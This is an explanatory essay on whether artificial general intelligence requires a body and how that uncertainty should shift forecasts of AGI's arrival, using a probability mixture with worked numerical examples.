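# How the possibility that AGI needs a body should affect forecasts of when it arrives

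## What it means for AGI to need a body, and how a date forecast is written

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people do. Cognitive work is work a person could do from a desk, such as reasoning, writing, planning, programming or learning a new subject. Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses, acts and learns. A household robot that learns on the job is embodied, as is a figure that learns to walk in a physics simulation, but a language model trained only on text is not.

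Some researchers hold that AGI requires embodiment, which is the necessity claim. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs et al., 2026), a report from a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, hypothesises that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for generally intelligent agents. Its main reason is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent, humans and other animals, all have bodies.

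Robots have lagged behind software, so if AGI needs a body, it might arrive later than the progress of language models suggests. How much later, if at all, depends first on what "needs a body" means, and people use the phrase to mean different things. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) gives several reasons for its title. The first is that AGI would be much less useful if it could not run a general-purpose robot. The second is that language is only an interpretation of reality, so a system that learns from text alone misses a good deal. The third is that most discerning researchers would not believe in AGI until they had seen it control a robot for a long time in live, uncontrolled conditions. The first reason concerns what deserves the name AGI, the second how a mind develops, and the third what would persuade researchers. A system could have all the relevant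 abilities years before anyone put it through such a robot trial.

### Is physical skill part of the definition?

*Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, proposes a scale of "Levels of AGI". It reviews nine existing definitions and finds that most concern non-physical tasks. One exception is the AI critic Gary Marcus's set of five tests for AGI, which includes working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The cooking test is a variant of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine must walk into an average American home and make coffee. Morris and colleagues leave such tasks out. They think physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. Their "Competent AGI" level requires a system to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

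*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws the line in the same place, deliberately omitting motor skill and touch in order to measure the mind and not its sensors and actuators. It divides human cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and vision, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. *Physical AI* (2026) uses "Physical AGI" for a more demanding target, a system that combines broad understanding with reliable action in the physical world.

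If the definition of AGI includes making coffee, AGI needs a body by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) treats the choice of tasks as a value judgement about which ones matter, and rightly criticises Morris and colleagues for not explaining theirs. The paper also says, about a related dispute over human-like processes, that it is bad practice to settle an open empirical question through a definition. The same applies to bodies. Including robots in the definition of AGI sets a different target and doesn't show whether a system needs a body to do cognitive work.

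### Does a mind need a body to develop?

Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their definition of AGI, but allow that a system may still need embodiment to build up the world knowledge that some cognitive tasks demand. Similarly, a retired sailor can teach navigation on land, but perhaps only because of the years at sea. This is the sense of the claim that AGI needs a body that matters for a forecast of cognitive AGI, and whether it is true is a question of fact, unlike the choice of definition.

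Tan and Jaiswal use the example of a banana to argue that AGI needs a body. Every explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat, they argue, rests in the end on other people having eaten bananas of that shade without harm. Text can pass on that conclusion, but someone had to eat the bananas to reach it. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) cites a 1963 experiment in which Held and Hein put pairs of kittens on a carousel. One kitten moved the apparatus, while the other rode along and received the same visual input. Only the kitten that controlled its own movement developed normal vision. The experiment shows that acting matters more than watching for a young animal's eyesight, but both kittens had bodies, so it doesn't show whether a body is necessary. It also leaves open whether a machine could get the same benefit from huge records of other people's actions,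 or from acting in an environment that is not physical.

By contrast, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence does not require a body. They point out that being an organism isn't necessarily a requirement just because all known intelligent agents are organisms. They break intelligence into motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that most of these require grounding, meaning a consistent tie between a system's symbols and something outside them, and that understanding causes also requires the system to act and observe the results, but that a system can do all this without a body. Their example is a program on a server that browses the web, keeps files as its memory, and writes and runs its own code. A cooperative human gets it past identity checks but supplies no ideas. If told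 to earn a certain sum by a deadline, the program could sell code fixes, compare the income from each line of work, and do more of what pays.

The argument works for the bar they set, but that bar is lower than AGI, because an agent might have all four properties and still do much cognitive work badly. They concede that a system may need embodiment to acquire physical intuition, but answer that intelligence does not require physical intuition. That may be true for someone who earns money online, but the answer is less convincing for an engineer planning how a crew will lift a girder, which is also cognitive work. The disagreement is therefore about how much cognitive work draws on physical intuition, and whether a system can acquire that intuition without a body.

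The claim also comes in stronger and weaker versions. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) sets out the strongest, in which a biological body, with its limits and metabolic demands, is part of what intelligence is, and a metal robot might not qualify. The paper rates this requirement as more contested than symbol grounding or causal reasoning. The version at issue in forecasting is weaker, and holds that developers can reach AGI only through systems that learn with a body. A still weaker view is that embodiment is the most likely route. Even Ma and Narayanan accept this, because they think a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build and so expect AI to arise first from embodiment. On that view bodies are the quick way to AGI, so a forecaster who mistook it for the claim that a body is necessary could move the date in the wrong direction.

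### Would a simulated body do?

Researchers who agree that AGI needs embodiment can disagree about what counts as embodied. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) describes an embodied agent as having a physical body with sensing and motor control. Fellous and colleagues also count simulated systems, provided that they sense and act on an environment that acts back on them. Paolo and colleagues use the broadest definition of the three, which covers anything that perceives its surroundings, acts on them, learns and adapts, including an intelligent router in a telecommunications network.

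These definitions can disagree about the same system. The money-earning program on its server has no body by Ma and Narayanan's definition, which requires spatial presence in the physical world, but it arguably has one by Paolo and colleagues' test. If such a program reached AGI, it would refute the claim that AGI needs a body under the first definition but not under the second. The definition at the start of this section falls between the two, because under it a simulated animal with limbs and senses has a body, but a router or a web-browsing program does not.

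Researchers also disagree about whether simulation is good enough in practice. Ma and Narayanan describe a minority camp, which they say includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that thinks agents can build adequate models of the world inside well-defined physics simulations. Paolo and colleagues expect simulators to replace datasets as the main concern of AI development. Tan and Jaiswal accept virtual environments in their definition, but insist that the real world is uncontrollable, runs in real time and never repeats itself, and that no simulated setting matches it. Ma and Narayanan reply to a similar worry that the lack of richness in digital environments is a practical limit, not a theoretical one. That may settle whether simulation could be good enough in principle, but forecasters still have to account for the time it takes to overcome practical limits.

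Whether a simulated body is enough could make a large difference to the forecast date. A simulated body is software, so developers can copy it thousands of times and, with enough computing power, run it faster than real time. A physical robot has to be manufactured, and it can practise only in real time. A forecaster who thinks simulation is enough could therefore accept that AGI needs a body and add little or no delay.

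### Probabilities for dates

A careful forecaster spreads the probability of AGI's arrival over many years instead of naming one. The usual form is a date distribution, which gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year.

A forecaster's credence in the necessity claim, written *p*, is the probability the forecaster gives to that claim. It measures the forecaster's uncertainty about something that is already either true or false. Suppose engineers have changed the design of a town's bridge, and nobody is sure whether the change requires a new permit. If the town's planner puts the probability at 30 percent, that number describes the planner's uncertainty rather than the bridge, because the permit rule either applies already or it doesn't.

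The planner then estimates how likely the bridge is to open by a given date in each case. Each estimate is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing if another is true. For example, P(open by 2029 | permit needed) = 30% means that if the town needs the permit, the bridge has a 30 percent chance of opening by the end of 2029. The figures below are invented.

| Open by the end of | If the town needs no new permit | If the town needs one | Overall |
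|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 0% | 14% |
| 2028 | 60% | 10% | 45% |
| 2029 | 90% | 30% | 72% |
| 2030 | 100% | 50% | 85% |
| 2031 | 100% | 70% | 91% |
| 2033 | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| 2040 | 100% | 95% | 98.5% |

The overall column is the average of the two cases, weighted 70 to 30 by the planner's credence. Each entry gives the chance that the bridge has opened by that date, so the entries never fall from one date to the next. Subtracting one entry from the next gives the chance that the bridge opens between those two dates. For 2029, that is 72 minus 45, or 27 percent.

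The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50 percent, so the bridge is as likely to open before that date as after it. The median is 2029 overall, 2028 if the town needs no permit, and 2030 if it does. A median of 2029 is not a prediction that the bridge will open in that year. The 10th percentile, where the cumulative probability reaches 10 percent, falls in 2027 and the 90th falls in 2031, so the planner can report a median of 2029 and an 80 percent range from 2027 to 2031.

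The right tail is the probability on very late dates. Here 9 percent remains after 2031 and 3 percent after 2033, all of it from the permit case. A tail is fat when it holds a lot of probability. This one includes the possibility that the authority refuses the permit and the bridge never opens, so the last column stays below 100 percent. That possibility is also a reason to quote medians, because an event that might never happen has no finite average date.

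Published AGI forecasts often give only part of a probability distribution. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2047 of machines that outperform humans at every task. A survey one year earlier had given 2060. Each of these dates is a single point on the curve and gives no information about its tails. They also quote LeCun, who in 2024 expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade" and added that the distribution has a long tail, but gave no percentages.

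The event being forecast matters as much as the percentages. In the 2023 survey, the median moved to 2116 when the question was about the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it affects society. In this report, a date for AGI means the date it first exists. Some forecasting questions include robot tasks in their definition of AGI, so their dates reflect progress in robotics whether or not a mind needs a body.

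To fill in the permit column, the planner needed to know, besides the rules, how long the authority usually takes, whether the town has already applied, and whether the builders can carry on in the meantime. If a permit takes six months and the steelwork will take another two years, the requirement may add no time.

The claim that AGI needs a body does not give a forecaster a date either. Fellous and colleagues make the claim and also give an outlook for 5, 10 and 20 or more years, but its entries are goals for brain-inspired engineering, and none of them is AGI. The 5-year list includes a hardware model of a mouse brain's full wiring, and the list for 20 years and beyond includes human-level touch. A reader could get a date by assuming that AGI must wait for human-level touch, but the claim that AGI needs a body does not imply this.

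## The view that needing a body puts AGI decades away

The simplest way to forecast AGI from the claim that it needs a body is to add an estimate of when a good enough body will exist. If AGI needs a body and that body is decades off, then AGI is decades off too. The reasons for thinking that intelligence needs a body are older than most of AI, and they come from different people than the reasons for thinking that a good enough body will take a long time to develop.

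In *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, traces the idea to Turing. Turing wrote in 1948 that the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine was probably to take a man and replace every part of him with machinery, then let the machine roam the countryside and find things out for itself. He rejected this plan as too slow and suggested starting with a brain that had little or no body and could work on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Much early AI research followed that list. Turing claimed that giving a machine a body would work, which is weaker than claiming that a machine needs one.

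Brooks has argued for decades that AI research should have started with robots. His best-known argument draws on the timeline of evolution. Life took roughly three billion years to get from single cells to animals with backbones, and another half a billion to reach humans, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. Perception and movement took nearly all of that time to evolve, so Brooks concluded that they are the hard part, and that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can get around in the world.

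The timeline is suggestive, but a skill can be recent because nothing favoured it earlier rather than because it is easy. *Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks, accepts that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but denies that the environments have to be physical. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them are much cheaper than experiments with robots.

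### Why thinking might depend on a body

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that the body shapes thought. Her paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes four fallacies that make AI look easier than it is, including the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. On that view, the body only delivers inputs and carries out instructions, so a computer with the brain's processing power and the right software would think as well as a person. Mitchell cites neuroscience research suggesting that the brain's systems for thinking are closely tied to those for sensing and moving. She also cites work in psychology and linguistics suggesting that people understand abstract ideas through bodily ones, as when we grasp a point or fall behind with our work. If that is right, a forecast based on processing power alone leaves out the body's role in thinking.

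This is good evidence about how people think, but weaker evidence about what a machine must have. Mitchell's subject is humanlike intelligence, and AGI as defined here could do the same work in an unhumanlike way. She also leaves open the question of how far embodiment, emotion and the other parts of human cognition can be disentangled. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a talk in which she made a milder point, that intelligence is hard to understand without considering the brain in its body and surroundings. Engineers have often built things before anyone understood them, so one could accept this point and still expect AGI without a body.

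In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), Ragnar Fjelland of the University of Bergen goes much further. He revives the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that computers could not acquire intelligence because they have no body, childhood or culture. Much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to put it into words. For example, a cyclist stays upright by steering through a series of small curves. A formula relates these curves to the bicycle's speed, but cyclists don't know it and wouldn't ride any better if they did.

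Fjelland admits that computers can learn some tacit knowledge. Expert Go players often can't explain a good move, yet DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion in 2016. But he thinks that Go belongs to an idealised world, that ordinary life requires an understanding of cause and effect, and that computers can't have this understanding because they can't intervene in the world. He describes a program that could tell huskies from wolves in photographs with 90 percent accuracy, but did so by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures.

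A child who saw a wolf on grass would soon give up the snow rule, and a program that could go and look for a wolf might too. The argument is weakest here, because software can now intervene in many things. The money-earning program that Ma and Narayanan imagine wouldn't learn much about wolves, but it would act and observe the effects. Fjelland's conclusion is also conditional. He says that computers will never acquire humanlike intelligence as long as they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world, so a robot that did all three might be an exception.

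*NeuroAI and Beyond*, the workshop report hypothesising that embodiment is necessary, gives a more constructive reason. Fellous and colleagues expect an agent that explores its surroundings, changes them and is changed by them to build up an understanding of how they work. The consequences of its actions would also give it suitable rewards and punishments to learn from. They add that a body may be key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already be showing, to "actual" general intelligence. That distinction may matter a great deal to a neuroscientist, but it matters much less for forecasting when AI will do nearly all cognitive work, because an AI that could design sound bridges would count as doing an engineer's work even if its intelligence were only simulated.

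### Why a good enough body might take decades

If AGI does need a body, the best argument that a suitable one is far off concerns hands. Brooks makes it in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Researchers have been trying to get robots to handle objects since about 1961, and the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Companies such as Figure and Tesla now hope to train humanoid robots on videos of people doing chores.

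Brooks thinks the videos leave out touch, which dexterity mostly depends on. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure in its hairless skin alone. He links to two films from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. In the first, this takes her seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles, fails to pick up a dropped match and takes about four times as long.

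Brooks argues that past successes with huge amounts of data don't show that data will solve this problem too, because in each case engineers already knew how to capture the right signal and prepare it for learning. Speech recognition uses sound-processing methods that engineers developed for telephone networks. Image recognition uses a network structure that its inventor based on studies of vision in cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which people invented to store language and send it elsewhere. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, so robots have no large archive of touch to learn from.

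He therefore calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers within decades at lower cost and equal quality. He thinks even a profitable humanoid with minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

This argument is strong for manual work, although it depends on nobody finding a substitute for human touch. It applies much less to cognitive work. One reader of the essay brought up a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds down a job. Brooks answered, reasonably, that her dexterity is very different from what a factory or a hospital ward demands, but he also mentioned that she works as a law clerk. Her case doesn't refute the claim that AGI needs a body, since she has a body and has used it all her life. It does suggest that legal reasoning doesn't need a sensitive hand, which is the part Brooks expects to be so difficult.

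Brooks also sets a high standard for what counts as embodied. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he distinguishes being embodied from being situated. A situated robot responds to what is going on around it. An embodied one also has a body whose actions immediately affect what it senses, through forces and inertia. A robot with a face that holds a good conversation is situated but, for Brooks, not really embodied. He thinks current training methods ignore the forces or try to cancel them out, which reduces robots to "characters in video games". By that standard, many of the simulated bodies that Fellous and colleagues accept would not count as embodied.

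### Moravec's paradox

Brooks's timeline is in line with Moravec's paradox, which people often cite as a reason to expect robots to be late. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. His explanation was that sensing and moving had evolved over a very long time, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. We find walking easier than reasoning because we have evolved to be much better at it.

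Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, thought this explanation was inadequate and proposed a version based on the size of the human genome in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. At one byte per synapse, recording their strengths would take 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, though at two bits per pair it would be nearer 750. On either figure, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to specify the strengths of all the synapses. Evolution can only have shaped the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

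Erdil then estimates how much computation that learning takes. The brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second, and a person lives for roughly 10⁹ seconds before the age of 30, so the total is 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. By late 2024 the leading AI systems already seemed to match or exceed the brain in computation, and they learned from far more data. So wherever people were still better, the brain had to have better methods of learning. Evolution had the best chance to refine those methods for skills such as vision and movement, which are very old and strongly affected survival and reproduction. Algebra is recent and has had little effect on who survived and reproduced.

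This also explains why the pattern is surprising. People tend to judge how hard a skill is by how much better the best performers are than everyone else. Nearly everyone walks well, while some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others, so mathematics looks harder than walking.

In a picture Erdil calls speculative, the abstract parts of mathematics and science should be among the first work that AI automates, along with software engineering, writing novels, making music and much of what senior managers do remotely. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons should take longer to automate. This order suggests an early date for cognitive AGI, because most desk work would be automated before most skilled manual work.

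The paradox supports a late date only if reasoning can't exist without the older skills beneath it. Moravec believed something like this about people, calling deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and saying that it works only because sensory and motor knowledge supports it. An optimist can conclude that such a thin layer should be easy to copy, while a pessimist can conclude that a machine would need the supporting knowledge too. Erdil's argument helps the optimist a little. If the genome has no room for a billion years of experience, each of us must learn about the physical world in a few decades, and a machine might do so too. But the size of the genome has no bearing on whether a machine could learn this from text and video.

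*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay sceptical of most predictions about AI, also questions whether the paradox is true. It argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it seems plausible because of which tasks get discussed. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright a picture is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. AI researchers find neither kind very interesting, so they discuss tasks that are easy only for people or only for computers. Among those tasks, the ones that are easy for people will always be hard for computers, and vice versa.

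I expect any fair sample of tasks would weaken the paradox as a general rule. Erdil's version is harder to dismiss because it gives reasons why a particular skill should come early or late, and it doesn't depend on the rule holding everywhere.

The essay's historical example is a stronger argument against predicting a date. Perception was one of Moravec's two hard problems, and computer vision improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013. The main scientific ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when he published his book in 1988, but researchers lacked the right hardware and the idea of using it. People who used the difficulty of vision in 1988 to estimate how long it would stay difficult had no way to foresee the breakthrough. The same may or may not happen in robotics, and the essay calls it false comfort to rely on robots staying bad.

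The essay comes close to the embodiment camp on one point, speculating that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a system could learn without the abilities that animals evolved first. So someone can reject Moravec's paradox as a guide to timing and still find it plausible that AGI needs a body.

### From a body to a date

These arguments may make it more believable that AGI needs a body, but concluding that AGI is decades away takes three more steps. A forecaster has to treat a plausible claim as certain, assume that a suitable body won't be available soon, and replace an uncertain delay with a fixed number of years. Taking all three steps is the fixed-delay error. The researchers' own dates show that few of them go that far.

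| | View of bodies | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Robots are the right foundation for AI research | No robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048; none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050 |
| Mitchell | Human intelligence may be inseparable from the body | None |
| Fjelland | Computers that are not in the world cannot reach AGI | Never |
| Fellous and colleagues | Embodiment is necessary, as a hypothesis | None for AGI |
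| LeCun | AI needs grounding in more than text | In 2024, several years if not a decade for human-level AI, with a long tail |

Only Fjelland clearly treats it as certain that AGI needs a body, and he concludes that AGI won't arrive at all, which is a different forecast from a late date. Fellous and colleagues offer the claim as a hypothesis, and Mitchell treats it as an open question. Even Brooks, in his essay on dexterity, grants that language models became fluent without any of the grounding in experience that everyone had expected them to need. He says this astonished him and other researchers.

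Brooks does go from saying that AGI needs a body to saying that a suitable one won't be available soon, at least for robots with humanlike hands. But many of his dates are for machines that customers can buy or put to work, and he warns against confusing the speed of research with the speed of deployment. If AGI needs a body to learn with, robots in one laboratory might be enough, and they could be much cruder than one that can safely lift an elderly patient out of bed. His date for the doglike robot is harder to dismiss because it concerns intelligence as well as hands. But it is a reason to expect AGI later only if AGI must come after such a robot, which again assumes that AGI needs a body.

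*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) keeps both dates in the table, and its list has no entry for AGI. It dates the dog "no earlier than" 2048, which rules out earlier years but leaves open how much later it might arrive. A reader who therefore expects AGI in 2048 is treating a lower limit for one kind of robot as a point forecast for AGI. That reader is also excluding every earlier date that they would still consider possible if they were unsure that AGI needs a body.

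Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the clearest example of someone who thinks text is not enough but doesn't conclude that AGI must be decades away. In July 2026, he explained at the RAISE conference why he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He had left Meta for his own startup, AMI, to build world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. In October he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A person could hold that view whether they expected AGI in five years or in fifty.

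LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end is about method and doesn't imply a date for AGI. A forecaster who agreed with him would still have to estimate how soon another method will work, as LeCun himself did in 2024.

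## The view that the claim should enter as one weighted possibility

A forecaster who is unsure whether AGI needs a body can average the forecasts for the two cases, as the planner in the bridge example did with the permit. In the combined forecast, the possibility that AGI needs a body moves some of the probability to later dates and leaves the rest where it was.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues generally for forecasts of this kind in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Well-informed people still disagree about when AI will transform the world, even though new evidence has led nearly all of them to expect it sooner. Anyone who gives a narrow range of dates must think that people whose estimates fall outside it are very unlikely to be right. Ord thinks this is unreasonable, because one's peers turn out to see things more clearly about half the time. He suggests that a reasonable approach would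 be to mix the views of three experts, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, whose median dates in 2023 were very different.

Ord writes about AI in general, but his argument applies well to the dispute over whether AGI needs a body, because neither side has an experiment that would settle it. To leave out either view, a forecaster would have to be almost certain that it is wrong.

### The formula

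Either the necessity claim is true or it is false, so AGI can arrive by a date *t* in only two ways. The chance of AGI by *t* is the sum of the two:

P(AGI by *t*) = P(AGI by *t* and a body is needed) + P(AGI by *t* and a body is not needed)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second if the first is true. Applying this rule to each half of the sum gives the mixture formula:

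P(AGI by *t*) = *p* × P(AGI by *t* | needed) + (1 − *p*) × P(AGI by *t* | not needed)

This formula is an instance of the law of total probability. It follows from the basic rules of probability when two cases exclude each other and cover every possibility, even though forecasters argue about how to average rival models. A critic can still dispute any of the numbers that go into it.

Besides the credence *p*, the formula needs the chance of AGI by *t* in each case. If a body is needed, that chance may not be close to zero even for early dates, because a simulated body might be enough or robots might improve quickly.

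Forecasters can easily overestimate the chance of AGI by a given date if they assume it doesn't need a body. Even then, today's language models may not be close to AGI. It might still require more computing power, or a way to make AI systems learn on the job, so a forecast that assumes no body is needed has to account for every other obstacle.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster gives 30 percent credence to the claim that AGI needs a body. The median wait, counted from January 2027, is 6 years (to the end of 2032) if the claim is false and 18 years (to the end of 2044) if it is true.

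Both waits are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The wait is therefore as likely to be more than twice the median as it is to be less than half of it. In this example, the log standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 1 in both cases. This gives about a 68 percent chance that the wait is within a factor of 2.7 of the median, which is 2.2 to 16 years if AGI doesn't need a body and 6.6 to 49 years if it does.

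A lognormal is a natural choice because it gives no probability to past dates and has a long right tail. Ord observes that the three experts' forecasts all have this skewed shape and differ mainly in how far it stretches. Choosing a lognormal is still a judgement, however. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning survey answers into a single curve requires judgement both in fitting a distribution to each answer and in combining the distributions.

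The end of 2030 is four years away. The chance of AGI by then is the share of the standard normal curve that lies below ln(4/median), with the median in years. If AGI doesn't need a body, the median is 6 years and ln(4/6) is −0.41, which gives 34.3 percent. If it does, the median is 18 years and ln(4/18) is −1.50, which gives 6.6 percent. The mixture is 0.3 × 6.6 + 0.7 × 34.3, or 26 percent.

| AGI by the end of | Years from January 2027 | If a body is needed | If it is not needed | Mixture, *p* = 30% |
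|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4 | 6.6% | 34.3% | 26.0% |
| 2035 | 9 | 24.4% | 65.7% | 53.3% |
| 2040 | 14 | 40.1% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| 2050 | 24 | 61.3% | 91.7% | 82.6% |
| 2100 | 74 | 92.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |

The case in which AGI needs a body still allows some chance of AGI by 2030, which may seem odd to readers who think of a body as a long-term project. Scott Alexander defends a similar assumption about new methods in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. If AGI needs another advance as big as the one behind language models, which is now nine years old, Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have already lasted. He gets a median wait of nine more years and a 25 percent chance that the advance comes within three. On the usual form of the rule, the chance of waiting at least another *x* years is 9/(9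 + *x*), which is 75 percent when *x* is 3.

The rule is crude, and progress in robotics may not follow it. But Alexander's main point doesn't depend on the rule. Someone can be sure that AGI needs something that doesn't exist yet and still be very unsure how long it will take to appear.

### Why the late dates move most

Giving some weight to the possibility that AGI needs a body, instead of assuming it doesn't, has a small effect on the early part of the forecast and a large effect on the late part.

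| | Not-needed case alone | Mixture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 0.3 |
| 25th percentile | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Median | 6.0 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| 75th percentile | 11.8 | 17.7 | 5.9 |
| 90th percentile | 21.6 | 35.7 | 14.1 |
| Mean | 9.9 | 15.8 | 5.9 |

The median moves from the end of 2032 to early 2035, but the 90th percentile moves much further, from 2048 to 2062, because probability builds up quickly in the early years and slowly later on. After 6 years, the not-needed case has reached 50 percent and the mixture 39 percent. The mixture is then rising by about five points a year, so it reaches 50 percent a little over two years later. After 21.6 years, the not-needed case has reached 90 percent and the mixture 80 percent. The gap is about the same size, but the mixture is by then rising by only about 0.7 points a year, so it takes another 14 years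 to reach 90 percent.

The mean moves by 30 percent of the difference between the two cases' means, which are 9.9 and 29.7 years. It is well above the median because a small chance of a very long wait raises it. The mean exists only because both lognormals rest on the assumption that AGI arrives eventually, which Fjelland, for one, would deny.

A forecaster who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AGI needs a body should change the forecast for the next few years only moderately. The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2050 changes more, from 8 percent if AGI doesn't need a body to 17 percent when both possibilities are weighted.

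Published forecasts have a similar shape. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045, where AGI means AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. The example mixture reaches the same three levels in late 2030, early 2035 and late 2044. Alexander's probability after 2045 comes mostly from the possibility of being "fundamentally wrong about everything" and has little to do with bodies. The gap between median and tail can be much wider than in the example. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) combines several weighted methods to forecast when AI will take over coding at the leading AI company. Eli Lifland's own forecast has a median of January 2030 and a 90th percentile of October 2070.

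People who publish forecasts like these have presumably allowed for every obstacle they could think of, including any need for a body. Using such a forecast as the not-needed case and mixing it with a later distribution would therefore count that obstacle twice. In February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That median is close to the 6 years in the example, but a forecaster who wants to use it should first estimate what it would have been if everyone had been sure that AGI didn't need a body. It would probably have been somewhat earlier.

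### Two ways to get the delay wrong

A forecaster who makes the fixed-delay error might start with a forecast that assumes AGI needs no body, decide that a good enough body is 30 years away, and add 30 years to every date.

A more cautious forecaster might make a different mistake and add 3.6 years to every date. The median arrival date is 12 years later if AGI needs a body than if it doesn't, and the probability that it needs one is 30 percent, so the expected delay seems to be 30 percent of 12, or 3.6 years.

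| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 26% | 53% | 83% | 97% | 8.2 years |
| Claim certain, fixed 30-year delay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 36 years |
| 3.6 years added to every date | 0.3% | 46% | 89% | 99% | 9.6 years |

The fixed delay puts the median at the end of 2062, by which time the mixture has already reached a 90 percent probability of AGI. About a third of the difference between the two medians comes from treating the claim as certain. Doing only that, while keeping the uncertain wait from the case where AGI needs a body, would raise the median from 8.2 to 18 years. Replacing that wait with a fixed 30-year delay adds another 18 years.

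The fixed delay also rules out AGI before 2057. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why we should not take such a conclusion at face value. They consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe. The overall chance, calculated with a formula of the same form as the mixture, is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The two one-in-a-thousand figures are guesses, but even rough guesses are enough to show that the report's figure is much too low.

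They add that an argument that something is impossible rules it out only if the argument is right, and that this applies to the argument that AGI can't arrive before 2057. A forecaster who is 90 percent sure of the 30-year delay, and otherwise accepts the forecast for the case where AGI doesn't need a body, should still give AGI a 3 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 9 percent chance by 2050.

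The forecaster who adds a fixed delay of 30 years gives AGI a slightly higher probability of arriving by 2100 than the mixture does. The fixed delay rules out delays of 60 or 100 years, while the mixture allows for them in the case where AGI needs a body.

Adding 3.6 years to every date gets the median roughly right, so the mistake is easy to miss, but it cuts the chance of AGI by 2030 from 26 percent to well under 1 percent. That is far too low, because there is a 70 percent chance that AGI doesn't need a body, in which case the claim causes no delay. If AGI does need one, the delay is probably much longer than 3.6 years. The planner in the bridge example wouldn't tell everyone to expect 30 percent of a permit delay, because the town will face either the whole delay or none of it.

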